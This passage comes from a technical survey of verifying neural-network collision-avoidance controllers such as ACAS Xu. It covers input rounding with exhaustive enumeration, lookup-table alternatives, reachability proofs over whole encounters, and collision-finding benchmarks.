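The methods so far leave the network unchanged and bound its outputs across each cell. A designer can instead change the controller by adding a small piece of code that rounds every measurement to the nearest value on a fixed list before passing it to the network. All the inputs that round to the same point form a cell, so running the network once at that point gives the scores for the whole cell, and no bounds are necessary.

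### From a continuum to a list

Jia and Rinard proposed this method for networks with few inputs. If $f$ is the network and $q$ is the rounding function, the controller becomes

$$f^q(x) = f(q(x)),$$

where $q(x)$ always belongs to a finite set $S$. For this controller, a property that requires $R$ of the output whenever the input satisfies $P$ reduces to

$$\forall s \in S_P : R(f(s)), \qquad S_P = \{\,q(x) : P(x)\,\}.$$

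The set $S_P$ contains every point that some input satisfying $P$ rounds to. It is a subset of $S$, so checking any property of this form takes at most one evaluation for each point in $S$.

Each input has its own rounding rule. For values spaced evenly at a step $s_i$ from a starting value $b_i$, the rule is

$$q_i(x_i) = s_i \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x_i - b_i}{s_i}\right) + b_i,$$

and for unevenly spaced values it picks the nearest one. Jia and Rinard rounded to the grid of the lookup table, so $q$ leaves every table point unchanged. The network trains only on those points, so the rounding does not affect training, and a designer can add it to a network that already exists.

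Input quantisation does not change the arithmetic inside the network, whereas the term "quantised neural network" usually means a network whose internal arithmetic has low precision. Low-precision arithmetic makes verification harder. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) shows that verifying such networks is PSPACE-hard for properties written in terms of fixed-width binary numbers, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably harder.

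### Checking 860,672 points

Jia and Rinard modified the HorizontalCAS code to generate a table that includes both speeds. Its grid has 32 distances from 0 to 56,000 ft, 41 values of each angle (one every 9 degrees), and four values of each speed, from 50 to 200 ft/s:

$$32 \times 41 \times 41 \times 4 \times 4 = 860{,}672 \text{ points}.$$

They trained two networks for a previous advisory of weak right and a τ of 5 seconds. The small one has five hidden layers of 50 units and gives the table's advisory at 96.87% of the points. The large one has seven hidden layers of 100 units and agrees at 98.54%. Rounding added about 2% to the running time.

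They tested property φ₉, which many verifiers take longest to prove. Most of the other properties involve speeds outside this table.

| Method | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, on several processor cores | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Enumerating 60 points for φ₉, on one core | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Enumerating all 860,672 points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

ReluVal took 275 times as long on the large network as on the small one, while a full enumeration took just over twice as long. But another verifier, Neurify, proved φ₉ on the original ACAS Xu network 17 times as fast as ReluVal, according to *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018). A similar speedup here would cut ReluVal's 171 seconds to about 10, which is still thousands of times as long as checking the 60 points takes.

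Jia and Rinard's formal statement of φ₉ requires the network to advise strong left, as does *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced ReluVal. In describing this test, Jia and Rinard instead write that the network must always advise "weak right", which is the previous advisory.

The number of points should also be corrected from 60 to 90. Sixty is the number of grid points inside the limits of φ₉: five distances, two angles to the intruder, one heading, two ownship speeds and three intruder speeds. But $S_P$ must also include any point outside the limits that an input inside them rounds to. The property allows angles down to −0.4 radians, and those below about −0.393 round to −0.471. This adds a third angle, and therefore 30 more points. They would take almost no time to check, but without them the proof misses nearly 3% of the angle range.

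The rounding code must also limit its results to the table's range. For example, property φ₉ includes intruders with a speed of 0, which the formula for evenly spaced values would leave unchanged, but the lowest speed in the table is 50 ft/s. A separate check should reject inputs far outside the range. Without it, the controller will treat an intruder flying at 900 ft/s as if it were flying at 200 ft/s.

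### What enumeration makes easier

Enumeration leaves no cell undecided. It uses only the network's outputs, so it works for any architecture. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues ran it in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) on networks with GELU units, which are smooth and so have no linear regions for a verifier to analyze. An engineer can also save the scores at every point and test each new property against the saved file, without running the network again.

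Enumeration can also be exact for the deployed system's arithmetic, because it runs the actual program instead of reasoning about an idealised one. Ordinary verifiers have difficulty with floating-point errors, but here those errors are part of the output being tested. The test must, however, perform the same operations in the same order as the controller in flight. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in double precision with rounding down, in which 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. The paper also constructs networks that exploit such differences to behave one way under verification and another way once deployed.

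Bak and Tran list evaluating the points in large batches on a graphics processor as an advantage of the method, but this may therefore give slightly different scores from those on board. It is safest to run the whole list on the flight computer, which looks practical even on slow hardware. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 514 microseconds per evaluation for the public ACAS Xu networks on a small embedded board. At that rate, checking one network of similar size at 860,672 points would take about seven minutes. Checking all 35 networks for Jia and Rinard's table, one for each combination of seven values of τ and five previous advisories, would take a little over four hours.

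### What rounding costs

The proof applies to the controller with rounded inputs, and Bak and Tran state that the safety of this system does not imply the safety of the original. For the original network, enumeration is only a test at 860,672 points, and its output could still have a narrow spike between them. Rounding moves every input to one of the tested points, so the rounded controller never reaches such a spike. The proof therefore covers the system used in flight as long as that system includes the rounding code, but it does not cover the network alone.

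A more serious difficulty is that a single output may not be right for the whole cell. This cannot happen with φ₉, which requires strong left everywhere. But for the safe regions derived from the motion of the aircraft, the set $A(x)$ of allowed advisories depends on the true position. The condition to prove for each grid point $s$ is then

$$f(s) \in A(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ that rounds to } s.$$

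One evaluation of the network gives $f(s)$, and the rest of the check is geometry. But the cells can be large. The one around a distance of 48,000 ft covers distances from 44,000 to 52,000 ft and is about 7,500 ft wide. If no advisory is safe throughout a cell, no controller that uses that grid can pass, and the grid has to be finer there.

Rounding also makes the scores jump at the edges of cells, so a little sensor noise can change the advice. The original network has the same problem at its decision boundaries, but enumeration makes the jumps easy to inspect. A measurement error smaller than a cell moves each rounded input by at most one step, so each point need only be compared with its neighbours, of which there are at most 242 in five dimensions. Checking the whole grid would take about 104 million comparisons of saved outputs and would find every place where such an error could turn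 strong left into strong right.

Rounding certainly discards the network's own outputs between the table points. Julian and colleagues describe an encounter in which the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near mid-air collision. In simulation, their first, large network had 18% fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, but the difference was only 1.4% with the final small networks, so rounding may lose little. Jia and Rinard reply that the ACAS Xu table itself uses the nearest grid point and performed acceptably in those simulations. But that evidence concerns a different table, and they did not simulate their own rounded networks. The accuracies of 96.87% and 98.54% don't measure the effect of rounding either, because they count only table points, where rounding changes nothing.

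A designer can recover some of the interpolation by rounding to a finer grid than the lookup table's and using the network's outputs at the new points. The next table shows how long verification would then take, assuming that the time is proportional to the number of points.

| Grid | Angle step | Speed step | Points | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the table | 9° | 50 ft/s | 860,672 | 0.4 s | 0.9 s |
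| All steps halved | 4.5° | 25 ft/s | 20.3 million | 9 s | 20 s |
| Halved twice | 2.25° | 12.5 ft/s | 548 million | 4 min | 9 min |
| Halved three times | 1.125° | 6.25 ft/s | 16 billion | 2 h | 4.5 h |

Each halving multiplies the work by 24 to 29, so rounding does not avoid the exponential growth, although each cell takes only about half a microsecond for the small network. Adaptive splitting can use large cells wherever the advice is constant, but with rounding the designer would have to build such cells into the rounding scheme. For five inputs the growth is still manageable. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid over the full operating ranges in the ACAS Xu standard would have about 1.2 billion points for each network. Checking them at Jia and Rinard's speeds would take 9 to 20 minutes per network.

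### Why not keep the table?

Bak and Tran observe that a controller with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table. The main reason to use a network instead of a table is that it takes less memory. The amount saved depends on what the table has to contain. The sizes below are for Jia and Rinard's grid with one previous advisory and one value of τ. They are calculated from the number of points and the layer sizes, with 32 bits per score or weight.

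| Stored form | Size | Agreement with the table | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all five scores | 17.2 MB | exact | exact |
| Table of best advisories, 3 bits each | 0.32 MB | exact | none |
| Large network | 0.25 MB | 98.54% | approximate |
| Small network | 0.04 MB | 96.87% | approximate |

The networks are 70 to 400 times smaller than the table of scores. But if the system needs only the best advisory, the large network saves hardly any space, and its advisory differs from the table's at 1.46% of the points.

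Christensen and colleagues remove such errors with a design called a Safety Net. They round the inputs, run the network at every grid point, and list the correct advisory for each point where the network is wrong. In flight, the system checks this list first and runs the network only if the point is not there. The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point even if the network is poor, but a worse network needs a longer list.

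For HorizontalCAS, the networks were right at 99.65% of the points, and the whole system takes 4.76 MiB. For VerticalCAS, they were right at 97.77%, and the system takes 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it for corrections. Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS Xu, whose table covers far more states. A fairer comparison is with a plain list of the best advisories for the same grids, which at one byte per point would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, less than the Safety Nets in both cases. Christensen and colleagues expect a more compact format to shrink the VerticalCAS system to about 20 MiB, but packing the plain list into four bits per point would shrink it to about 17 MiB. Safety Nets might still save memory on the much larger ACAS Xu tables, but these results do not show that they would.

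Boniol and colleagues question whether ACAS Xu needs networks at all. They store its advisories as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no tests on the bits of the rounded inputs. Each graph stores identical parts only once, so large areas with the same advice take up little space. Each of the five tables, one per previous advisory, has nearly 90 million states and takes 944 MB. The corresponding diagram reproduces the table exactly in 1.8 to 2.8 MB, while nine networks for the same table take about 0.5 MB. The diagrams were faster than the networks on every processor tested. On one board, the diagrams averaged 7 microseconds and the networks averaged 514.

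A diagram also makes properties easy to check, because the software can combine it with a second diagram that describes the forbidden behaviour and see whether any of that behaviour remains. Boniol and colleagues used this method to find that φ₈ holds for the table, although Katz and colleagues had found it false for the network. Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the public networks with the tables point by point. The networks agreed with the tables at 92% to 99% of the states where the tables advise clear of conflict, but at only 57% to 70% of those where they advise a turn. Some of this mismatch may come from comparing different versions of ACAS Xu. The tables in the comparison have ten values of τ and about 450 million states, while the networks learned from a table with nine values and 120 million states.

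The diagrams have one important drawback, which is that they do not keep the scores. ACAS Xu uses the scores to deal with uncertain measurements. It takes several possible states of the encounter, weights each by its probability, and chooses the advisory with the best weighted average score. It also combines scores when there are several intruders. Suppose that two states are equally likely, and that higher scores are better:

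| | Strong left | Clear of conflict | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder in the first position | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Intruder in the second position | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 8 | 5 |

Clear of conflict has the best average score, although it is not the best advisory in either state. A diagram of best advisories cannot reproduce this decision, and neither can the Safety Nets of Christensen and colleagues, which learn only which advisory is best. A network of a few megabytes trained on the scores can approximate the decision.

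If enumeration shows that strong left has the best score at every possible state, then strong left also has the best average score, so a property like φ₉ still holds after averaging. A property that only forbids clear of conflict, such as φ₃, may hold at every grid point but fail when the system combines the scores from several of them.

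## Extending the proof from one decision to a whole encounter

Checking a cell shows which advisories the network can give there. To rule out a collision, an engineer also has to know where those advisories take the aircraft, what the network can advise at the new position, and so on until the encounter ends. The proofs based on safe regions avoid this by starting from a set of states that the aircraft cannot leave under any allowed advisory, but someone has to find that set first. Without such a set, the engineer can follow the aircraft from decision to decision, either forwards from the start of an encounter or backwards from a collision.

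### Marking every cell the aircraft can reach

Julian and Kochenderfer described the forward method in 2019 for controllers in general. A verifier first lists, for each cell $c$, the set $A_c$ of advisories that the network can give anywhere in the cell. For each advisory $a$ in $A_c$, the equations of motion then give a region $R_{c,a}$ that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later. Every cell that overlaps this region counts as reachable. If $\mathcal{R}_t$ is the set of cells reachable after $t$ seconds, the next set is

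$$\mathcal{R}_{t+1} = \{\,c' : c' \cap R_{c,a} \neq \emptyset \text{ for some } c \in \mathcal{R}_t \text{ and } a \in A_c\,\}.$$

The program starts by marking all the cells in which an encounter can begin, then applies this step repeatedly. If it marks a cell that contains a collision, the proof fails. If a step gives the same set as the step before, every later step will too, so reaching that point without marking a collision cell proves safety for all future time. The sets could in principle cycle instead of settling, and the engineer would then have to look for the cycle. In Julian and Kochenderfer's collision-avoidance experiments, the sets always settled.

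The previous advisory is part of the state because it selects the next network, so the program also has to record which advisory led to each marked cell. The lists $A_c$ do not depend on how the aircraft move, so an engineer can compute them once and reuse them to test different assumptions about pilots.

The method over-approximates at every step. It treats each advisory in $A_c$ as possible at every point of the cell, encloses the motion in a simple shape, and marks a whole cell even if the shape overlaps only a corner of it. A completed proof is therefore sound, but a marked collision cell may be a false alarm. The errors build up because each step starts from every marked cell in full. If a cell's region $R_{c,a}$ overlaps the cell itself, the cell stays marked forever, even if the real system would leave it immediately. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore kept dividing such cells when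 they built the mountain-car grid.

### One second of a VerticalCAS encounter

VerticalCAS has simple enough motion to work through by hand. Let $h$ be the intruder's height relative to the ownship and $v$ the ownship's vertical speed in feet per second, and let the intruder fly level. If the ownship accelerates vertically at $a$ for one second, then

$$h' = h - v - \tfrac{1}{2}a, \qquad v' = v + a.$$

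For a cell with $h$ between $h_{\min}$ and $h_{\max}$ and $v$ between $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$, and an acceleration between $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$, Julian and Kochenderfer bound the next state by

$$\begin{aligned} h_{\min} - v_{\max} - \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max} \;\le\;& h' \;\le\; h_{\max} - v_{\min} - \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\min},\\ v_{\min} + a_{\min} \;\le\;& v' \;\le\; v_{\max} + a_{\max},\\ 2h_{\min} - v_{\max} \;\le\;& 2h' + v' \;\le\; 2h_{\max} - v_{\min}. \end{aligned}$$

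The last line works because the acceleration cancels in the sum: $2h' + v' = 2h - v$.

Suppose the intruder is 100 to 110 ft above the ownship, the ownship is climbing at 0 to 2 ft/s, and the only advisory the network can give in this cell is to descend at 1,500 ft/min. Julian and Kochenderfer model the pilot's response as an acceleration of −12.2 ft/s², plus or minus $\delta$. The table shows the next state for a perfect response ($\delta = 0$) and for $\delta = 5$ ft/s². The last row assumes that the neighbouring cells are also 10 ft by 2 ft/s.

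| | δ = 0 | δ = 5 ft/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Relative height h′ | 104.1 to 116.1 ft | 101.6 to 118.6 ft |
| Vertical speed v′ | −12.2 to −10.2 ft/s | −17.2 to −5.2 ft/s |
| 2h′ + v′ | 198 to 220 | 198 to 220 |
| Cells marked | 4 | 14 |

Without the third constraint, the region for δ = 5 would include a height of 101.6 ft with a vertical speed of −17.2 ft/s. That combination is impossible because the height requires the gentlest response and the speed requires the strongest. The third constraint excludes it, since $2h' + v'$ is 186 at that point, below the minimum of 198.

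The next step starts from all the marked cells, with τ one second lower, and uses the network for a previous advisory of "descend". One cell has already become at least four, even with a perfect pilot.

### How much error VerticalCAS tolerates

The full analysis begins with every cell marked at τ = 40 seconds. At each step the program also marks the highest and lowest cells, since an intruder could arrive from above or below with less than 40 seconds left. When τ reaches zero, the aircraft have lost horizontal separation and must be at least 100 ft apart vertically. They may have to stay apart indefinitely, because the intruder could be flying in the same direction at the same speed. With perfect responses, the marked cells stopped changing 29 seconds after τ reached zero, and none of them contained a collision.

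Julian and Kochenderfer then increased δ until the proof failed.

| δ (ft/s²) | Smallest separation at τ = 0 | Smallest separation after settling | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | 530 ft | yes |
| 1 | 375 ft | 530 ft | yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | 510 ft | yes |
| 3 | 200 ft | 510 ft | yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | 420 ft | yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | 420 ft | yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | – | no |

The proof at 5 ft/s² succeeds with a margin of only one foot. The failure at 6 ft/s² could be due to the method's errors, so the real tolerance may be higher.

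Even δ = 5 does not cover every response that the designers considered when they computed the lookup table. It covers their ranges for all eight climb and descent advisories, but under clear of conflict they let the pilot accelerate at up to 10.7 ft/s² in either direction, while the proof allows only 8 ft/s². They also let the intruder accelerate vertically at up to an eighth of gravity, while the proof assumes that it flies level.

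Narrower ranges are hard to avoid with this method. Dynamic programming weighs an unlikely collision against the cost of frequent alerts, but the forward analysis counts a collision as a failure however improbable it is. Sydney Katz and colleagues therefore combined the lists of possible advisories with a probabilistic model of the motion. In outline, they bound the probability $P_t(s)$ of a collision within $t$ steps of state $s$ by assuming the worst advisory the network might give:

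$$P_{t+1}(s) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, P_t(s'),$$

where $c$ is the cell containing $s$ and $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under advisory $a$. The result is a limit on risk instead of a proof that no collision is possible, and it depends on the probabilities in the model being right.

The VerticalCAS proof is consistent with the results of Teuber and colleagues, who found unsafe advisories in six of their eight VerticalCAS networks. They tested different, larger networks and applied a stricter test, looking for unsafe advisories in every state that satisfied their invariant, whether or not an encounter could lead there. The forward analysis covers only states reachable from the start of an encounter, so a network can pass it despite giving bad advice in other states.

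### A pilot who reacts late

A pilot may take several seconds to respond to an advisory, so Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for a delay of up to three seconds by letting the ownship follow any of the last three advisories. They also recorded the sequence of advisories that led to each marked cell. With nine advisories, each cell can have up to 9³ = 729 such sequences.

With this delay and δ = 0, the program marked many collision cells because the advisories can reverse repeatedly. Suppose the intruder is just above the ownship and the network advises descending, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship climbs past the intruder's height, and the network may then advise climbing because the intruder is now below. If the pilot has begun to descend by then, the ownship heads back towards the intruder.

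Julian and Kochenderfer fixed this by modelling a rule outside the network that allows one reversal and keeps the previous advisory in force if the network tries to reverse again. With this rule, the analysis found no reachable collision. The proof therefore applies only to the network used with the rule.

### HorizontalCAS at two fixed speeds

Turning aircraft are harder to follow. An aircraft that flies at speed $v$ and turns at a constant rate $u$ for one second moves

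$$v\,\frac{\sin u}{u} \text{ forwards} \quad\text{and}\quad v\,\frac{1-\cos u}{u} \text{ sideways},$$

with $u$ in radians per second. At 200 ft/s, a turn of 3.5 degrees per second takes the ownship 199.9 ft forwards and 6.1 ft sideways. Julian and Kochenderfer write each aircraft's new position as its position after straight flight plus small corrections for turning, and bound each term separately. They then rotate the result, because the coordinates are relative to the ownship and turn with it, and enclose it in a box. To keep these bounds tight, they used networks trained on the intruder's $x$ and $y$ coordinates, as Irfan and colleagues did for ACAS sXu.

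The analysis starts at τ = 80 seconds with every cell marked, and at every step it adds cells at the edge of the sensing range. With exact turn rates, a zone with no marked cells opens around the ownship as τ falls, and the set of marked cells stops changing 115 seconds after τ reaches zero. At that point the proved separation is 1,046 ft, about twice the required 500 ft.

Like the fixed speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s, the other assumptions are narrow. The intruder flies straight, and so does the ownship when the advisory is clear of conflict. Weak turns are exactly 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns exactly 3.5. (The paper's table of turn rates gives strong left the same sign as weak right, apparently by mistake.) The designers had allowed the intruder to turn at up to 1 degree per second, and the ownship at up to 1.5 when the advisory is clear of conflict.

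When the analysis allowed for even a slight error in the turn rates, a collision became reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer then recomputed the lookup table with a lower penalty for alerting and trained new networks on it. The new networks begin alerting at greater distances and tolerate an error of 0.2 degrees per second, but they alert more often. This tolerance covers only a fifth of the turn rates that the designers allowed for the intruder.

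The proof also depends on the small difference in speed between the two aircraft. It failed when both flew at the same speed, because errors in the analysis let the intruder get closer than a real one could. An intruder that is as fast as the ownship and can turn as sharply may really be able to chase the ownship into a collision, in which case even a better analysis could not prove safety.

The proof also failed when sensor errors were included. Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the measured position to be wrong by up to 5% of the distance, which is 1,000 ft for an intruder 20,000 ft away. This enlarged the cells, and ReluVal took about a hundred times as long to check them. Many of the enlarged cells allowed both strong left and strong right whatever the previous advisory was, so the analysis could not rule out endless reversals that end in a collision. Julian and Kochenderfer suggested penalising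 reversals more heavily or adding a rule like the one for VerticalCAS, but reported no proof with either change.

### Working backwards from a collision

A forward analysis of the original ACAS Xu networks would have to start from every possible initial position, heading and pair of speeds. Clavière and colleagues did this for only one pair of speeds and did not obtain a complete proof. Bak and Tran instead start from the much smaller set of collisions and search for encounters that could have led to them.

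Jia and Rinard rounded the network's inputs. Bak and Tran instead round the relative position in $x$ and $y$, the ownship's heading and the two speeds, and then calculate the inputs from the rounded values. Their position cells are therefore squares instead of pieces of rings.

Straight sides help because the motion is linear when written in the right variables. While the ownship turns at a constant rate of $c$ radians per second, its position and velocity satisfy

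$$\dot{x} = v_x, \quad \dot{y} = v_y, \quad \dot{v}_x = -c\,v_y, \quad \dot{v}_y = c\,v_x.$$

A single matrix multiplication therefore takes any set with flat faces back one second without approximation, and the result also has flat faces. A range of speeds and headings forms a curved piece of a ring in $v_x$ and $v_y$. Bak and Tran enclose this piece in a polygon with five corners at the start, which is the only approximation.

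The algorithm takes one piece of the collision set and the advisory in force during the last second, then proceeds as follows.

1. Move the piece back one second using that advisory's turn rate.
2. List all the rounded states that overlap the result.
3. For each of the five possible earlier advisories, run the corresponding network on every listed state. Keep the states in which the network gives the advisory from step 1, because the others cannot have led to this collision.
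4. If a kept state lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft, where encounters begin, report that the piece is unsafe.
5. Otherwise, repeat the process from the kept states. If the network gave the right advisory in all the listed states, the set can go back another second in one piece. If not, divide it along the boundaries between rounded states and continue with the parts that remain.

A piece is safe when no states are left to trace backward. The algorithm would never finish if a path went back forever without reaching the start of an encounter, but Bak and Tran never saw this happen.

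Their first theorem is that the rounded system is safe if the algorithm finds every piece safe. Suppose the algorithm finds every piece safe, but some encounter ends in a collision. The encounter's last state would lie in one of the starting pieces. Its state one second earlier would be in the set found by step 1, and the network would give the right advisory there, so step 3 would keep it. The same holds for each earlier second back to the start of the encounter, where step 4 would have reported the piece as unsafe, which contradicts the assumption.

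Whenever the algorithm finds an unsafe path, Bak and Tran pick a starting state from it and simulate the system from there with the original, unrounded networks. If no collision occurs, they halve one of the rounding steps and try again. The second theorem states that this process eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original one.

Suppose every state in a small ball of starting states receives the same sequence of advisories and ends in a collision. Each second of motion is an invertible linear map, so the ball arrives at the collision as an ellipsoid with nonzero volume. Once the starting pieces are small enough, one of them lies entirely inside the ellipsoid, and any path traced back from it is one that ends in a real collision. If no such ball exists, the process still ends in theory, because computers store numbers with finite precision, but it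 could take impossibly long.

Teuber and colleagues object that Bak and Tran analyse only a surrogate for the real system. This limits what their safety proofs show, as with any rounded controller, but it doesn't undermine the collisions they find, because Bak and Tran reproduce each one in the original system.

### Collisions in the original ACAS Xu networks

Bak and Tran assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory immediately and exactly. These assumptions favour the system, but the search still usually found a collision with the original networks in less than a minute.

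In one of these encounters, the collision avoidance system causes the collision. The ownship is flying at 114 ft/s, and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 ft/s. The published starting state implies that the intruder would pass about 4,300 ft away if the ownship flew straight. But when the intruder is 54,540 ft away, the network advises a weak right turn. It keeps the ownship turning right for almost a minute, through nearly 90 degrees, until the aircraft are 254 ft apart.

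In another case the network advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but a slow ownship still cannot get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range, which would probably require retraining. A third collision comes at the end of a 159-second encounter with an intruder flying at only 390 ft/s. Shortly before the collision, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right when the angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause, so it may affect safety as well as complicate how the domain is stated.

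Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore limited the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s and kept the intruder's full range of 0 to 1,200 ft/s. With this restriction, they proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof failed for ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, and by rounding more finely, they found a collision in the original system with the ownship at 964 ft/s. That encounter ends with the aircraft 498.5 ft apart, barely inside the limit.

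To find out whether simulation would have revealed the same problems, Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks. They ran 100 batches with the aircraft at the same altitude and 100 with τ counting down.

| | Same altitude | τ counting down |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in a simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
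| Fastest ownship in a collision found backwards | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |
| Slowest intruder in a simulated collision | 928 ft/s | – |
| Slowest intruder in a collision found backwards | 390 ft/s | – |

In the simulated collisions at the same altitude, the ownship averaged 133 ft/s and the intruder 998 ft/s. (The paper's text describes the ownship as the fast aircraft, but its averages show the opposite.) Simulation showed that the networks are unsafe, but even 150 million encounters gave a misleading picture of the conditions under which they fail. An engineer relying on those simulations might have concluded that an ownship flying faster than 500 ft/s was safe.

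The collision rates do not estimate the risk in real traffic, because the simulations drew all speeds and angles uniformly from their ranges.

### Between the one-second checks

Both methods check for collisions only once a second, when the controller makes a decision. Whether this matters depends on how far the aircraft can move between checks.

The gap between checks probably doesn't matter for HorizontalCAS. The two aircraft can approach each other at no more than 385 ft/s, and every moment is within half a second of a check. The distance can therefore fall at most 193 ft below the proved 1,046 ft, which leaves 853 ft. This argument covers the original networks with exact turn rates. An engineer would need to repeat it for the retrained networks, using the separation proved for them.

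The VerticalCAS result has a smaller margin. Between two checks, the vertical gap can dip below the smaller of the two measured values by at most one-eighth of the ownship's largest acceleration. For δ = 5, that acceleration is 18.4 ft/s², so the gap could dip by 2.3 ft, more than the 1 ft margin. For δ = 4, the margin is 13 ft. If the separation is smallest at τ = 0, as the reported values suggest, δ = 4 ft/s² is the largest whole-number tolerance that the table supports in continuous time.

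The gap is serious for ACAS Xu because a whole collision could take place between two checks. If two aircraft each fly at 1,200 ft/s and meet head-on, they approach at 2,400 ft/s, and one can cross the 1,000 ft wide collision circle around the other in 0.42 seconds. The proof for fast ownships does not rule out such a collision, but the collisions that Bak and Tran found are still real.

Bak and Tran note that they could extend the method to continuous time by enlarging the set of collisions. At 2,400 ft/s, the radius of the collision disc would have to grow from 500 to 1,700 ft to include every state within half a second of a collision. The disc's area and the number of starting pieces would both grow about 12-fold at the same rounding. Many states in the larger disc would not belong to any collision, so the search could also report false alarms.

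### Star sets on small groups of encounters

It is also possible to run the unrounded networks forwards without a fixed grid, by carrying a set of possible states through the motion and the networks in turn. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, do this with star sets. A star set is a polytope together with an affine map, which is how nnenum stores its pieces:

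$$\{\,c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \;:\; C\alpha \le d\,\},$$

where the inequalities $C\alpha \le d$ describe the polytope, and the centre $c$ and directions $v_1, \dots, v_m$ define the map. Passing the set through a layer's weights changes only the centre and the directions, so it takes little work.

The program has to split the set whenever several advisories are possible, and the number of sets grows much faster if it doesn't record which advisory belongs to which set. If the networks can give two advisories from each set, a program that keeps this record has 512 sets after ten steps, while one that combines every set with every advisory seen anywhere has 781,250.

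Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested ten encounters, including a head-on approach, tail chases and intruders closing from either side. Each has fixed speeds and headings, and the ownship starts anywhere in a rectangle 10,000 ft by 400 ft. The aircraft fly at the same altitude, so the controller uses only five of the 45 networks. It acts every two seconds instead of every second. The tools NNV and nnenum both reported that the ownship stays safe in all ten encounters.

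On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter and NNV took 39 hours. Part of the difference is that NNV encloses the solutions of the nonlinear equations of motion, while nnenum replaces the equations with a linear approximation that it derives from simulations within each set. Without a bound on the approximation error, nnenum's result is not strictly a proof.

The two tools also analysed slightly different systems. In two of the encounters, the head-on approach and one of the tail chases, they gave different advisories at some steps. In that tail chase, their simulated positions for the ownship differed by 243 ft on average and about 1,100 ft at most. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest that different solvers or slightly different models of motion may be responsible. When both tools find an encounter safe, their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

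These results do not conflict with the collisions Bak and Tran found, because fixed speeds and headings leave out almost all encounters. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues state that their tests are not meant to cover the whole state space. An earlier version of their work with Johnson, *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, reported that NNV ran out of memory on the encounter with an intruder chasing from behind when the ownship's position was uncertain in both directions. They therefore had to limit the uncertainty to one direction.

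In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues use nnenum for the decisions and a second tool, Verse, for the motion. Verse uses simulated examples to estimate how quickly nearby paths can drift apart. This estimate is correct only with high probability, so the resulting reachable set could miss some states. It therefore doesn't give the same kind of guarantee as a cover made of proved cells.

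### Benchmarks since 2023

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, proposed eight tests that gradually widen the set of encounters. All of them start with the intruder at least 60,760 ft away and flying straight. Sheikhi and Bak also simulated each test a million times with the aircraft at the same altitude, and another million times with more than 25 seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

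| Test | What varies | Collisions per million, same altitude | Collisions per million, τ above 25 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | distance | 2,333 | 0 |
| T2 | both speeds | 5,963 | 0 |
| T3 | intruder's heading | 2,258 | 0 |
| T4 | distance, heading | 687 | 3 |
| T5 | distance, intruder's speed | 258 | 5 |
| T6 | both speeds, heading | 22 | 0 |
| T7 | distance, both speeds | 4 | 0 |
| T8 | distance, both speeds, heading | 8 | 0 |

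The paper labels these rates both as percentages and as collisions per million. The table shows them in collisions per million, assuming the original figures are percentages. This assumption gives whole numbers and puts T8 close to the 11 collisions per million that Bak and Tran found under similar conditions.

No tool could prove T8 for these networks, because it is false. The simulations contain collisions in all eight tests at the same altitude, and the collision that Bak and Tran found at 964 ft/s falls within the part of T8 with τ above 25 seconds, where a million simulations produced no collisions. Sheikhi and Bak had judged in 2023 that the available tools could not fully verify T8. For these networks, the useful task is to map the safe encounters. The tests could still serve as proof targets for a better set of networks.

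Sheikhi and Bak also proposed harder versions with position errors of 100 ft, slightly inaccurate turns, or a delay of up to a quarter of a second. When they let the intruder turn steadily throughout T8, collisions rose from 8 per million to between 411 and 599 per million, depending on the direction and rate of the turn. Any proof that assumes the intruder flies straight therefore leaves out encounters that, under this uniform sampling, are at least 50 times as likely to end in a collision.

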